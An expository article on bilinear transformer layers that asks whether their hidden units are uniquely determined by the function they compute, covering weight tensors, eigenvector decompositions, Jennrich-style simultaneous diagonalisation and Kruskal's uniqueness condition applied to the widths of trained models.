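# Uniqueness of the rank decomposition of a bilinear layer's tensor

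## The bilinear layer, its tensor and its hidden units

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that computes two linear projections of its input, multiplies them entry by entry, and maps the products linearly to its output. It can replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A standard MLP layer has one input projection followed by a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In a bilinear layer, the multiplication is the only nonlinearity, so every output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. The weights form a third-order tensor, which is an array of numbers with three indices, and each hidden unit adds one term to it. Whether a different set of equally many hidden units could produce the same polynomial is a question about the uniqueness of tensor decompositions.

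### Definition and origin

Let the input x have n entries and the output m entries, and let the layer have R hidden units; R is its width. The layer computes

f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

where W and V are R × n matrices, P is an m × R matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write w_r and v_r for the r-th rows of W and V, and p_r for the r-th column of P. The same function is then a sum over hidden units:

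f(x) = Σ_r p_r (w_r·x)(v_r·x).

Hidden unit r consists of two input vectors, w_r and v_r, and an output vector, p_r. It multiplies the inner product of x with w_r by the inner product of x with v_r, then adds p_r times the result to the output.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested the bilinear layer inside a transformer as a variant of the gated linear unit. A gated linear unit passes one of two projections through a nonlinear function and then multiplies the two, while the bilinear layer omits the function. SwiGLU, the variant that many current language models use, has the Swish function, z·sigmoid(z). Shazeer credited the bilinear variant to Dauphin and colleagues, who suggested it in 2016 and credited Mnih and Hinton's 2007 language models.

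Shazeer cared about performance, and interest in what such a layer's weights mean came later, when Sharkey (2023) showed in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that the layer can be written using only linear operations and a third-order tensor. He pointed out that if the input is a combination of several features, the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and each pair can be studied separately. This isn't possible in a ReLU layer, because whether a unit is on depends on all the features at once. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) then trained image classifiers and language models with bilinear layers and analysed their weights without running data through them.

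### From the weights to the tensor

Multiplying out one hidden unit gives, for output a, the terms p_ra w_ri v_rj x_i x_j over all pairs of inputs i and j. Collecting the coefficients over all units gives the weight tensor T, an m × n × n array with entries

T_aij = Σ_r p_ra w_ri v_rj, or in short T = Σ_r p_r ⊗ w_r ⊗ v_r.

Here ⊗ is the outer product, which forms every product of one entry from each vector. For a fixed output a, the slice T_a is an n × n matrix, and f_a(x) = xᵀ T_a x.

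T holds more than the function does. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part A satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. This happens because both sides of the matrix receive the same x. What remains is the symmetrised tensor S, with entries

S_aij = ½ (T_aij + T_aji) = ½ Σ_r p_ra (w_ri v_rj + w_rj v_ri).

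The smallest example is a single unit with two inputs and one output that computes x₁x₂. If w picks out x₁ and v picks out x₂, then T has a 1 in position (1, 2) and zeros elsewhere. Exchanging w and v moves the 1 to position (2, 1) but changes neither the function nor S, which has ½ in both positions.

Nothing further drops out, since one can read S off from the function alone. For a symmetric matrix S_a, expanding f_a(x + y) gives f_a(x) + f_a(y) + 2xᵀS_a y. Setting x and y to the unit inputs e_i and e_j, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, yields the polarisation identity:

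S_aij = ½ [f_a(e_i + e_j) − f_a(e_i) − f_a(e_j)].

Evaluating the layer on n(n + 1)/2 inputs (131,328 for n = 512) thus recovers every entry of S. Conversely, S determines the function, because f_a(x) = xᵀS_a x. Two bilinear layers of any widths therefore compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal.

Here, "the same function" means agreement on every input. Two quadratic polynomials that agree on an open region, however small, agree everywhere. Since f(cx) = c²f(x), agreement on all inputs of length one also implies agreement everywhere. This matters because transformers usually normalise the vectors that enter a layer. But if the inputs that actually occur fill only a subspace, they do not determine the entries of S outside that subspace.

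### Biases

Many layers add constant vectors b and c to the two projections, which makes the hidden activations (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). This fits the same framework at the cost of one input. Append a constant 1 to x to form x′ = (x, 1), append b to W as a last column and c to V likewise, and the activations become (W′x′) ⊙ (V′x′), a bilinear layer without biases on n + 1 inputs. Multiplying out shows the parts:

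(Wx ⊙ Vx) + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + (b ⊙ c).

The biases therefore add both a linear part and a constant, whereas the bias of an ordinary layer adds only a constant. In the enlarged tensor S′, the n × n block holds the quadratic coefficients, the last row and column each hold half of every linear coefficient, and the corner holds the constant. The function still determines S′ even though the last input never varies, because a polynomial determines its coefficients. Adding a constant vector after P requires one more hidden unit, whose two input vectors both select the constant input.

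Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. The exception was a toy task in which the network decided whether an image resembled a hidden target or its negative. That decision requires a threshold, and without biases the network fitted quadratic regularities in the training data that did not generalise.

### The question of uniqueness

Some changes to the weights leave the function the same. We can reorder the hidden units, rescale p_r, w_r and v_r by three numbers whose product is 1 (which includes flipping the signs of two of them), or exchange w_r with v_r, which alters T but not S. These changes are trivial because they do not turn a hidden unit into a different one. Can the weights change in any other way, at a given width, without changing the function?

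A purely linear layer PWx shows why the answer might be no. Replacing W by MW and P by PM⁻¹, for any invertible R × R matrix M, leaves the layer unchanged, so its hidden units are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The entrywise product in a bilinear layer blocks this substitution. If the two hidden vectors Wx and Vx could vary freely and independently of each other, only reordering and rescaling would be compatible with the product. However, both vectors come from the same x, and when R exceeds n they cannot fill the R-dimensional hidden space. Other sets of hidden units may therefore be possible, and how much freedom there is in choosing them is not obvious from the formula.

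The question of uniqueness only makes sense at a fixed width. With spare units, one can always split p_r into a sum of two vectors and give each its own copy of w_r and v_r. Less trivially, the identity ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²] turns one unit with two different input vectors into two units that each square a single projection. The function stays the same, but the new units have input vectors w_r + v_r and w_r − v_r. *Bilinear*, the documentation page of a code library for these layers, describes this trick as a way to make the two input matrices equal by doubling the hidden width.

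The mathematical theory concerns sums of the form Σ_r p_r ⊗ w_r ⊗ v_r. An outer product of three nonzero vectors is a rank-one tensor. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) defines the rank of a tensor as the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it exactly. A CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition is a sum with this number of terms. The weights of a bilinear layer already give T as a sum of this form, which is a CP decomposition if no shorter sum equals T. Checking this can be difficult because computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard in general, though it can be easy for particular tensors.

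The decomposed form also makes these layers practical to train. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the three matrices have about 3.1 million entries in total, while T has 512³, or about 134 million.

The hidden units of a layer are *identified* when every layer of the same width that computes the same function has the same units up to trivial changes. They are *finitely identified*, a weaker property, when only finitely many sets of units, again up to trivial changes, give the function. The function determines only S, so whether the units are identified depends on S, whereas the standard theorems about CP decompositions apply to a given tensor such as T. Another layer might have the same S but a different T, and the difference need not come from exchanging w_r with v_r in some of the units. So a proof that T has only one CP decomposition does not by itself show that the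 function identifies the hidden units.

Identification can fail. If p_r is zero, w_r and v_r can be anything. R units can therefore be identified only if no smaller number of units computes the same function, because otherwise the last unit could have a zero output vector and arbitrary input vectors. If two units have the same pair of input vectors, the function determines only the sum of their output vectors. Such coincidences are rare among all possible weights, and many theorems exclude them by being *generic*, meaning that they hold for all weights outside a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid that set with probability one. Trained weights are not drawn at random, and training can push units towards zero or towards one another, so a generic theorem gives strong reason to expect identification in a trained layer but does not guarantee it.

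Whether the hidden units are identified matters to anyone who wants to understand a network by examining them. If they are, a description such as "unit 317 multiplies a negation signal by a sentiment signal" tells us how the function has to be built at that width. If they aren't, a second layer could behave the same on every input without having such a unit, and the description would apply only to the result of one training run. Sharkey noted that the choice of feature directions in a bilinear layer will always be somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps have no preferred basis. That is right for W and V separately, but it doesn't settle the question for the whole layer, where the entrywise product ties them together. Pearce and colleagues mostly avoided the hidden units and instead chose an output direction and computed the eigenvectors of its symmetric matrix. Those eigenvectors are orthogonal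 by construction, which they expected to limit interpretability when many eigenvectors matter. Identified hidden units would provide directions that are still determined by the function but don't have to be orthogonal, though a uniqueness theorem can't show whether those directions mean anything to a human reader.

### How well trained bilinear layers perform

The question is of practical interest partly because networks with bilinear layers perform nearly as well as those with the best gated layers. Shazeer trained encoder-decoder transformers to fill in missing spans of text, keeping parameters and computation equal across layer types, and measured log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). After 524,288 steps, the bilinear model reached 1.648, compared with 1.677 for ReLU, 1.663 for the original gated linear unit, which uses a sigmoid, and 1.636 for SwiGLU. These are single runs,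 but in repeated shorter runs the bilinear models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.005, and ReLU, bilinear and SwiGLU ranked in the same order.

Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. After the same number of passes over the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321; SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear layer needs less computation. They also converted the existing model TinyLlama-1.1B by gradually removing the nonlinear part of its SwiGLU layers over 120 million tokens, then training it for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and received the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

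The largest models trained from scratch in this group have roughly 500 million parameters and come from Riggs's *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. He found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same" in how much training they needed to reach a fixed loss. His headline figure of about 4% more data is for models in which he also replaced the attention mechanism. His tensor variants did much worse at the size of GPT-2 small, which he attributed to a training recipe that others had closely tuned for standard attention at that size. These results are not evidence about frontier models, which are far larger.

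### The widths of trained layers

Uniqueness theorems depend on the relative sizes of n, m and R. A layer's width is usually described by the ratio R/n, called the expansion factor. For image classifiers, it is natural to count the final classification matrix as part of P, which gives ten outputs, one per class. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), contains the smaller of two classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a one-layer language model.

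| Model | Source | n | m | R | R/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-infilling transformer | Shazeer | 768 | 768 | 2,048 | 2.67 |
| MNIST classifier | Pearce and colleagues, *Weight-based Decomposition* | 300 | 10 | 300 | 1 |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Pearce and colleagues, *Weight-based Decomposition* | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 3 |
| MNIST classifier | Pearce and colleagues, *Bilinear MLPs* | 512 | 10 | not stated | – |
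| TinyStories, 6 layers | Pearce and colleagues, *Bilinear MLPs* | 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| FineWeb, 12 layers | Pearce and colleagues, *Bilinear MLPs* | 768 (inferred) | 768 (inferred) | 3,072 (inferred) | 4 |
| FineWeb, 16 layers | Pearce and colleagues, *Bilinear MLPs* | 1,024 (inferred) | 1,024 (inferred) | 4,096 (inferred) | 4 |
| FineWeb, about 500M parameters | Riggs | 1,152 | 1,152 | not stated | – |

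The widths for the two FineWeb models (FineWeb is a large collection of web text) are inferred from their reported architectures and parameter counts. Pearce and colleagues report that the models follow the architectures of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, whose widths are those in the table, and that they have 162 and 335 million parameters. With three MLP matrices per layer, a vocabulary of 32,000 and separate input and output embeddings, the inferred widths give about 162 and 334 million. An expansion factor of 3 would give the smaller model about 20 million too few parameters, so 4 is very probably right. For Riggs's models, the figure of 1,152 comes from the name of a SwiGLU model in the same series. A factor of 4 would also fit his total of about 500 million parameters, but that total is too imprecise to show which is right.

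Some factors are below 4 because a bilinear layer has three matrices where an ordinary MLP has two. To keep the parameter count equal, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Even after that cut, every language model whose hidden width is known or inferred has at least two and a half times as many hidden units as inputs. In such a layer, the vectors w_r cannot all be linearly independent, and neither can the v_r or the p_r.

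## Why one output leaves the hidden units free and several outputs together can fix them

Someone who looks at a single output of a bilinear layer sees only the total of the hidden units' contributions to it, which is too little to tell the units apart. To see why, pick an output direction u, either a single coordinate of the output or a combination of several. Along u, the layer computes

u·f(x) = Σ_r (u·p_r)(w_r·x)(v_r·x) = xᵀQx,

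where Q is the symmetric n × n matrix Σ_a u_a S_a. Mathematicians call such a function a quadratic form.

### The freedom in a single output

Take four inputs and the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which two hidden units can compute by multiplying x₁ by x₂ and x₃ by x₄. The following identity holds for every number t:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + t x₃) + x₃(x₄ − t x₁).

On the right-hand side, the first product contributes an extra t x₁x₃ and the second an extra −t x₁x₃, which cancel. Each value of t therefore gives a different pair of hidden units for the same function. At t = 5, for instance, the first unit multiplies x₁ by x₂ + 5x₃, and no trivial change turns the new pair back into the old one. The function needs both units, so the freedom does not come from a spare one. A product of two linear forms (expressions such as w·x) has a symmetric matrix of rank at most 2, while the Q of this function has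 rank 4.

Other quadratic forms have the same kind of freedom. Let Q have p positive and q negative eigenvalues. Then we can write

Q = A J Aᵀ, with J = diag(I_p, −I_q),

where A has p + q linearly independent columns and J is a diagonal matrix with p entries of 1 followed by q entries of −1. In this form, xᵀQx is a sum of p squares (a_i·x)² minus a sum of q more, where the a_i are the columns of A. Now let M be any matrix that preserves J, meaning that M J Mᵀ = J. Replacing A by AM gives (AM) J (AM)ᵀ = A J Aᵀ = Q, so the function stays the same. If all the signs are positive, the matrices M are rotations and reflections, and if both signs occur, M can also mix positive columns with negative ones. There is no further freedom in A, because the columns of any two choices span the same space and some M must therefore relate them.

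A positive column a and a negative column b combine into one hidden unit, because (a·x)² − (b·x)² = ((a + b)·x)((a − b)·x). Each leftover column becomes a unit that squares a single projection. One output therefore needs only max(p, q) units, which is at most n. When R units have 2R linearly independent input vectors, M has R(2R − 1) free parameters. R of these only rescale each w_r against its v_r, and the other 2R(R − 1) change the units themselves. For two units, t traces one curve through a four-parameter family. If the input vectors are linearly dependent, the count is different, but either fewer units would suffice or some M changes the existing ones. A layer with one output and at least two hidden units is therefore never identified.

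### Eigenvectors and singular vectors as conventions

The eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues picks one decomposition out of this family,

Q = Σ_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

where the eigenvectors z_i have length one and are perpendicular to each other. In the notation above, the columns of A are √|λ_i| z_i. Requiring perpendicular columns removes the freedom in M, apart from signs and order, as long as the nonzero eigenvalues are all different. If two of them coincide, one can still rotate their eigenvectors into each other. This happens for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, whose eigenvalues are ½, ½, −½ and −½.

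The convention is useful because it makes the output along u a weighted sum of squares without cross terms, and because keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in an MNIST classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%.

But the eigenvectors are generally not the input vectors of the hidden units, even in a layer with one unit. If the unit's input vectors w and v have length one and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) has eigenvectors along w + v and w − v, with eigenvalues (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2. The first eigenvector lies halfway between w and v, and the second is perpendicular to the first. With several units, each eigenvector usually mixes input vectors from many of them.

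Orthogonality also depends on how we scale the inputs. If we divide the first input by ten and multiply the first columns of W and V by ten, the layer's outputs stay the same, and its hidden units are the old ones in new coordinates. But the eigenvectors of the new Q are not the old eigenvectors in new coordinates, because stretching one axis does not preserve right angles. There is some reason to use the usual notion of length in a transformer, since the normalisation before a layer uses it, but a sum of products of linear forms is defined without any notion of length.

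In a six-layer TinyStories model, Pearce and colleagues studied an output feature that becomes active when a negation such as "not" occurs together with negative sentiment. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The feature's matrix Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. By the factorisation above, the terms for these eigenvalues equal a single product of two linear forms, and the cosine between the two forms' vectors is (0.62 − 0.66)/(0.62 + 0.66), or about −0.03. The product of two nearly perpendicular signals fits Pearce and colleagues' description of the circuit as an AND gate. Still, the product need not be one of the layer's 2,048 hidden units, because many units can add up to it. It also captures only part of the feature, since the approximation from the two eigenvectors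 had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

Across three language models, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximations where the feature was active. If the two eigenvalues have opposite signs, the approximation is one product, whose factors are unique up to scale and order. If they have the same sign, it is a sum of two squares, and we can rotate the two projections freely.

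For cases with no obvious output direction, Pearce and colleagues used a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD). They reshaped the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and n² columns, then computed its ordinary SVD, which yields orthogonal output directions and a matrix Q_i for each. The eigenvectors of Q_i give input directions. In an MNIST classifier, the leading output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. They did not find the results much easier to interpret than those for separate digits. Here too, the directions are selected by requiring orthogonality, and the output vectors p_r of a trained layer need not be orthogonal.

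Applying the eigenvector method to every output and combining the results also gives a decomposition of the whole tensor. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this decomposition has up to 262,144 squared terms, compared with 2,048 products from the hidden units. The eigenvectors for one output are orthogonal to each other but overlap with those for other outputs. The method treats each output separately, so it doesn't use the constraint that the same hidden units must produce all of them.

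### What a second output adds

Let the layer in the example have a second output, so that the two outputs are

f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and f₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄.

The original units produce both outputs, with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we substitute the units x₁(x₂ + t x₃) and x₃(x₄ − t x₁), their sum is still f₁, but their difference is f₂ + 2t x₁x₃, so the second output is wrong unless t = 0.

To rule out every other pair of units, consider all the combinations of the two outputs:

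αf₁ + βf₂ = (α + β) x₁x₂ + (α − β) x₃x₄.

If both coefficients are nonzero, the matrix of this form has rank 4, so the form is not a product of two linear forms. The only combinations that are such products are therefore multiples of x₁x₂ or x₃x₄. Suppose a layer of width two computes f₁ and f₂. Neither output is a multiple of the other, so the layer's 2 × 2 output matrix is invertible and each hidden product is a combination of f₁ and f₂. One must be a multiple of x₁x₂ and the other a multiple of x₃x₄. Because polynomials factor uniquely, the linear forms in each product are fixed up to scale and order, and these determine the output vectors. The two units are therefore identified in the full sense, from the function alone.

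### Simultaneous diagonalisation

A more general argument applies to the weight tensor T. It came from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains a table of measurements by a few underlying factors. A single table leaves the factors ambiguous because a matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many decompositions into rank-one terms. A purely linear layer is ambiguous for the same reason. Robert Jennrich found the first uniqueness proof for several tables that share the same factors, and Harshman published it in 1970. For a layer, that proof requires at least as many outputs as hidden units. *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1* (Harshman, 1972) showed that two tables can be enough if each factor changes by a different percentage from one table to the other. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*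 (Sivan, 2026) mentions that chemists use the same property to recover the spectra of pure substances from mixtures.

In the form that Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, gives, the theorem has three conditions:

- The vectors w_r are linearly independent.
- The vectors v_r are linearly independent.
- No two of the vectors p_r are proportional.

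Then T has rank R, and its decomposition into R rank-one terms is unique up to reordering and rescaling. Either of the first two conditions implies R ≤ n.

The proof compares two combinations of the slices of T. Let g and h be two output directions, and set G = Σ_a g_a T_a and H = Σ_a h_a T_a. Each slice is a sum of the same matrices w_r v_rᵀ with different weights, so

G = Wᵀ D_g V and H = Wᵀ D_h V,

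where D_g is the diagonal matrix with entries g·p_r and D_h the one with entries h·p_r. G and H have the same outer factors and differ only in the middle.

Suppose first that R = n. Then W and V are square and invertible, and for almost every h none of the numbers h·p_r is zero, so H has an inverse. Multiplying gives

G H⁻¹ = Wᵀ D_g V V⁻¹ D_h⁻¹ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ = Wᵀ (D_g D_h⁻¹) (Wᵀ)⁻¹.

V cancels, leaving an eigendecomposition of GH⁻¹. The eigenvectors are the vectors w_r, and the eigenvalue of w_r is the ratio (g·p_r)/(h·p_r). The eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, because GH⁻¹ is generally not symmetric. Two units share a ratio for every choice of g and h only if their output vectors are proportional, which the third condition excludes. Random g and h therefore make all the ratios different with probability one. Each eigenvalue then occurs only once, which determines every w_r up to scale.

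The other input vectors, v_r, are the eigenvectors of Gᵀ(Hᵀ)⁻¹. Its eigenvalues are the same ratios, so we can pair each v_r with the w_r that has the same ratio. Once we know the input vectors, the equations T_a = Σ_r p_ra w_r v_rᵀ are linear in the entries p_ra, and they have only one solution because the matrices w_r v_rᵀ are linearly independent.

If R is smaller than n, H has no ordinary inverse, so a generalised inverse, the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, replaces H⁻¹. As *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) notes, this version yields exactly R distinct nonzero eigenvalues. In the two-output example, we can let G and H be the two slices. The first matrix then has eigenvalue 1 for the direction of x₁ and −1 for that of x₃, while the transposed one has 1 for x₂ and −1 for x₄. Matching the eigenvalues pairs x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄.

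This procedure finds the layer's units, and T has no other decomposition into R or fewer terms, even one that violates the three conditions. Suppose that T equals another sum of R terms, with input matrices W′ and V′. G and H depend only on T, and both have rank R, so W′ and V′ must also have rank R. The same calculation then shows that the rows of W′ are eigenvectors of GH⁻¹ with nonzero eigenvalues, so they are the vectors w_r up to order and scale. The rest follows as before. A sum with fewer than R terms is impossible because it would give H a lower rank. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) also notes that the proof that the algorithm works is a proof of uniqueness. People often call the algorithm "Jennrich's algorithm", although Koiran points out that the one Harshman credited to Jennrich in 1970 did not use diagonalisation.

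The condition on the output vectors is necessary at any width. If p₁ and p₂ are proportional, we can rescale the units so that p₁ = p₂, and every output then contains the matrices w₁v₁ᵀ and w₂v₂ᵀ only as a sum. That sum has other decompositions:

w₁v₁ᵀ + w₂v₂ᵀ = w₁(v₁ + t v₂)ᵀ + (w₂ − t w₁)v₂ᵀ.

In a layer with one output, every p_r is a single number, so all the p_r are proportional and the freedom affects every unit. With two outputs, there can be any number of vectors p_r with no two proportional. Harshman also observed that uniqueness can break down in stages, because when some ratios coincide, only the factors that share them become ambiguous.

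Among the trained layers whose widths are known, only the smaller MNIST classifier, which has R = n, is narrow enough for this theorem. Almost all choices of weights for a layer of that shape satisfy the three conditions, but this classifier was trained with weight decay, which could leave some units with weights near zero. The theorem also concerns T rather than the symmetrised tensor S. In S, each unit with two different input vectors contributes two terms with the same output vector, so the ratios come in equal pairs and the argument needs changes.

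### Where the argument fails for wider layers

When R exceeds n, the argument fails because V no longer cancels. V is now an R × n matrix, and its product with any n × R matrix has rank at most n, so that product cannot be the R × R identity. GH⁻¹ usually still exists, but the w_r are no longer its eigenvectors. They cannot all be eigenvectors, because an n × n matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only n of them up to scale. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units has 2,048 vectors w_r, but such a matrix has only 512 eigenvectors up to scale.

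The failure is also visible in the slices. When R = n, the matrices GH⁻¹ for different g share their eigenvectors, so any two of them commute. With more units than inputs, they generally don't, but Koiran cites a theorem by Volker Strassen that AB − BA has rank at most 2(R − n) for any two such matrices A and B.

Wider layers may still have uniquely determined units. Harshman reported experiments on synthetic data in which 8 by 8 tables apparently determined ten factors uniquely. He left a proof, which could not use the pseudo-inverses, for later work. Koiran and Sivan have since found efficient algorithms for some tensors with R above n, each under conditions that guarantee uniqueness.

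## Kruskal's condition and the widths of trained layers

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem that also holds for some layers with more hidden units than inputs. The argument from simultaneous diagonalisation requires the w_r to be linearly independent, and likewise the v_r. Kruskal's theorem requires less of each set of vectors, and its condition applies to the three sets jointly. The condition allows layers up to about one and a half times as wide as their input. In language models whose widths are known or inferred, the layers are 1.8 to 2.7 times as wide as the condition allows.

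### Kruskal rank

The rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of linearly independent columns. Its Kruskal rank is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, so a single dependent set can lower it. Take the 3 × 4 matrix with columns

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

The first three columns are independent, so the rank is 3. No two columns are proportional, but the last is the sum of the first two, so those three are dependent and the Kruskal rank is 2. If we replace the last column with a second copy of (1, 0, 0), the rank stays at 3 and the Kruskal rank drops to 1. If any column were zero, the Kruskal rank would be 0.

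For a bilinear layer, let k_P, k_W and k_V be the Kruskal ranks of the vectors p_r, w_r and v_r. (W and V store their vectors as rows, so k_W and k_V are, strictly speaking, the Kruskal ranks of Wᵀ and Vᵀ.) All three are at most R. Also, k_P is at most m, and k_W and k_V are at most n.

### The theorem

Kruskal's theorem says that if R is at least 2 and

k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2,

then T has rank R, and its decomposition into R rank-one terms is unique up to reordering and rescaling.

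The theorem behind simultaneous diagonalisation is the special case with k_W = k_V = R and k_P ≥ 2. The sum k_W + k_V + k_P is then at least 2R + 2, as Kruskal's condition requires, with equality when k_P = 2.

Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, writes Kruskal's condition in a form that shows how it improves on the older theorem. The shortfall of the output vectors is R − k_P, the amount by which their Kruskal rank falls below R, and the shortfalls of the w_r and v_r are defined likewise. Kruskal's inequality holds exactly when the three shortfalls add up to at most R − 2. The older theorem allows the output vectors a shortfall of up to R − 2 but requires the input vectors to have none. Kruskal's theorem allows any division of this total among the three sets. If each set has a shortfall of (R − 2)/3, all three Kruskal ranks equal (2R + 2)/3,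 and R is a little less than one and a half times that rank.

In a layer with four inputs, four outputs and five hidden units, the three Kruskal ranks sum to 12 if every four of the p_r are linearly independent, and likewise every four of the w_r and of the v_r. Kruskal's condition requires a sum of at least 12 for five units and 14 for six. The theorem also accounts for Harshman's synthetic experiments, in which 8 by 8 tables seemed to determine ten factors. Ten factors require a sum of 22. If two of the Kruskal ranks are 8, the third must be at least 6, so six or more tables in general position are enough.

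### Why the three ranks add up

Kruskal's proof has a reputation for being difficult, and there are several later ones. In *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) prove the theorem by examining which combinations of the slices of T have unusually low rank. This is similar to the two-output example above, where we found the hidden units by working out which combinations of the outputs were single products.

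For an output direction u, the combined slice is

Σ_a u_a T_a = Σ_r (u·p_r) w_r v_rᵀ.

A unit drops out of this sum if u is perpendicular to its output vector. Pick any k_P − 1 units. Some direction u is perpendicular to their output vectors and to no others, since any further output vector is independent of the ones we picked. The number of units that remain is

s = R − k_P + 1,

and each contributes a matrix of rank one, so the combined slice has rank at most s.

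The same low rank might come about in another way. More than s units could remain, with matrices that partly cancel. Kruskal's inequality rules this out. Suppose that k_W ≤ k_V (otherwise exchange their roles) and that at least k_V units remain. Choose k_V of them. Their vectors v_r are independent, so the rank of their sum is the dimension that their vectors w_r span, which is at least k_W. At most R − k_V other units remain, and each can lower the rank by at most one. The combined slice therefore has rank at least

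k_W + k_V − R.

This number exceeds s precisely when k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2. One R comes from the units that might cancel, and the other from the units that u does not switch off. If between s and k_V units remain, their v_r are linearly independent, and the rank again exceeds s because the inequality implies k_W > s.

So the directions u for which the combined slice has rank at most s are exactly those that switch off at least k_P − 1 units. We can find these directions from T without knowing its decomposition. They form subspaces, one for each choice of k_P − 1 units, and the vectors perpendicular to each subspace form the span of those units' output vectors. Blomenhofer and Lovitz intersect these spans to reduce their dimension one step at a time, until only the lines through the individual p_r remain.

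Any other decomposition of T into R or fewer terms must produce the same subspaces, so it must have R terms and the same output vectors up to scale. Repeating the argument with the roles of the three indices exchanged fixes the w_r and the v_r up to scale. To show that each p_r goes with the right w_r and v_r, one again switches off all but s units and checks that a wrong pairing would give the combined slice the wrong rank.

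### The limit of about one and a half times the input

For generic weights the Kruskal ranks are easy to find. As Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the uniqueness of the canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors*, note, each of them is simply the smaller side of its matrix, since any n vectors drawn at random from an n-dimensional space are independent with probability one. Kruskal's condition becomes

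min(m, R) + 2 min(n, R) ≥ 2R + 2.

In a transformer layer m = n. If R is at least n, the left-hand side is 3n, and the condition is

R ≤ (3n − 2)/2 = 1.5n − 1.

*Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives the same range. The expansion factor R/n therefore has to stay just below 1.5.

In the six-layer TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues, each of the three Kruskal ranks is at most 512, so their sum is at most 1,536. Kruskal's condition requires a sum of at least 4,098 for 2,048 hidden units. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the condition can hold for at most 767 hidden units.

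Shazeer's text-infilling model, with an expansion factor of 8/3, does better but still fails the condition. Its 768 inputs and outputs give a sum of 2,304, while its 2,048 hidden units again require 4,098. With this many inputs and outputs, the condition covers at most 1,151 hidden units. Enlarging the model at the same expansion factor doesn't help, because the requirement is 16n/3 + 2 and the sum is only 3n.

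| Layer | n | m | R | Largest possible sum | Required sum | Largest width covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier, *Weight-based Decomposition* | 300 | 10 | 300 | 610 | 602 | 304 |
| TinyStories, 6 layers | 512 | 512 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 4,098 | 767 |
| Text-infilling transformer | 768 | 768 | 2,048 | 2,304 | 4,098 | 1,151 |
| FineWeb, 12 layers (inferred widths) | 768 | 768 | 3,072 | 2,304 | 6,146 | 1,151 |
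| TinyStories, 1 layer | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 6,146 | 1,535 |
| FineWeb, 16 layers (inferred widths) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 3,072 | 8,194 | 1,535 |

The sums in the table are upper limits for every matrix of the given shape, so no choice of weights, trained or not, could satisfy Kruskal's condition at the widths of the language models. Biases add one input, which raises the largest width that can satisfy the condition by only one.

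Image classifiers have far fewer outputs, and for them the theorem goes only slightly beyond the number of inputs. When m is at most n and R at least n, the condition says that

R ≤ n + (m − 2)/2.

Every two outputs beyond the second thus allow one more hidden unit. The larger MNIST classifier of Pearce and colleagues, whose width is unknown, has 512 inputs and ten outputs, so the condition covers generic weights at widths up to 516. For the smaller classifier, the largest possible sum exceeds the required one by 8, but whether the classifier meets the condition depends on its trained weights. If two of its output vectors were proportional, k_P would be 1 and the sum would be at most 601, one less than the theorem needs.

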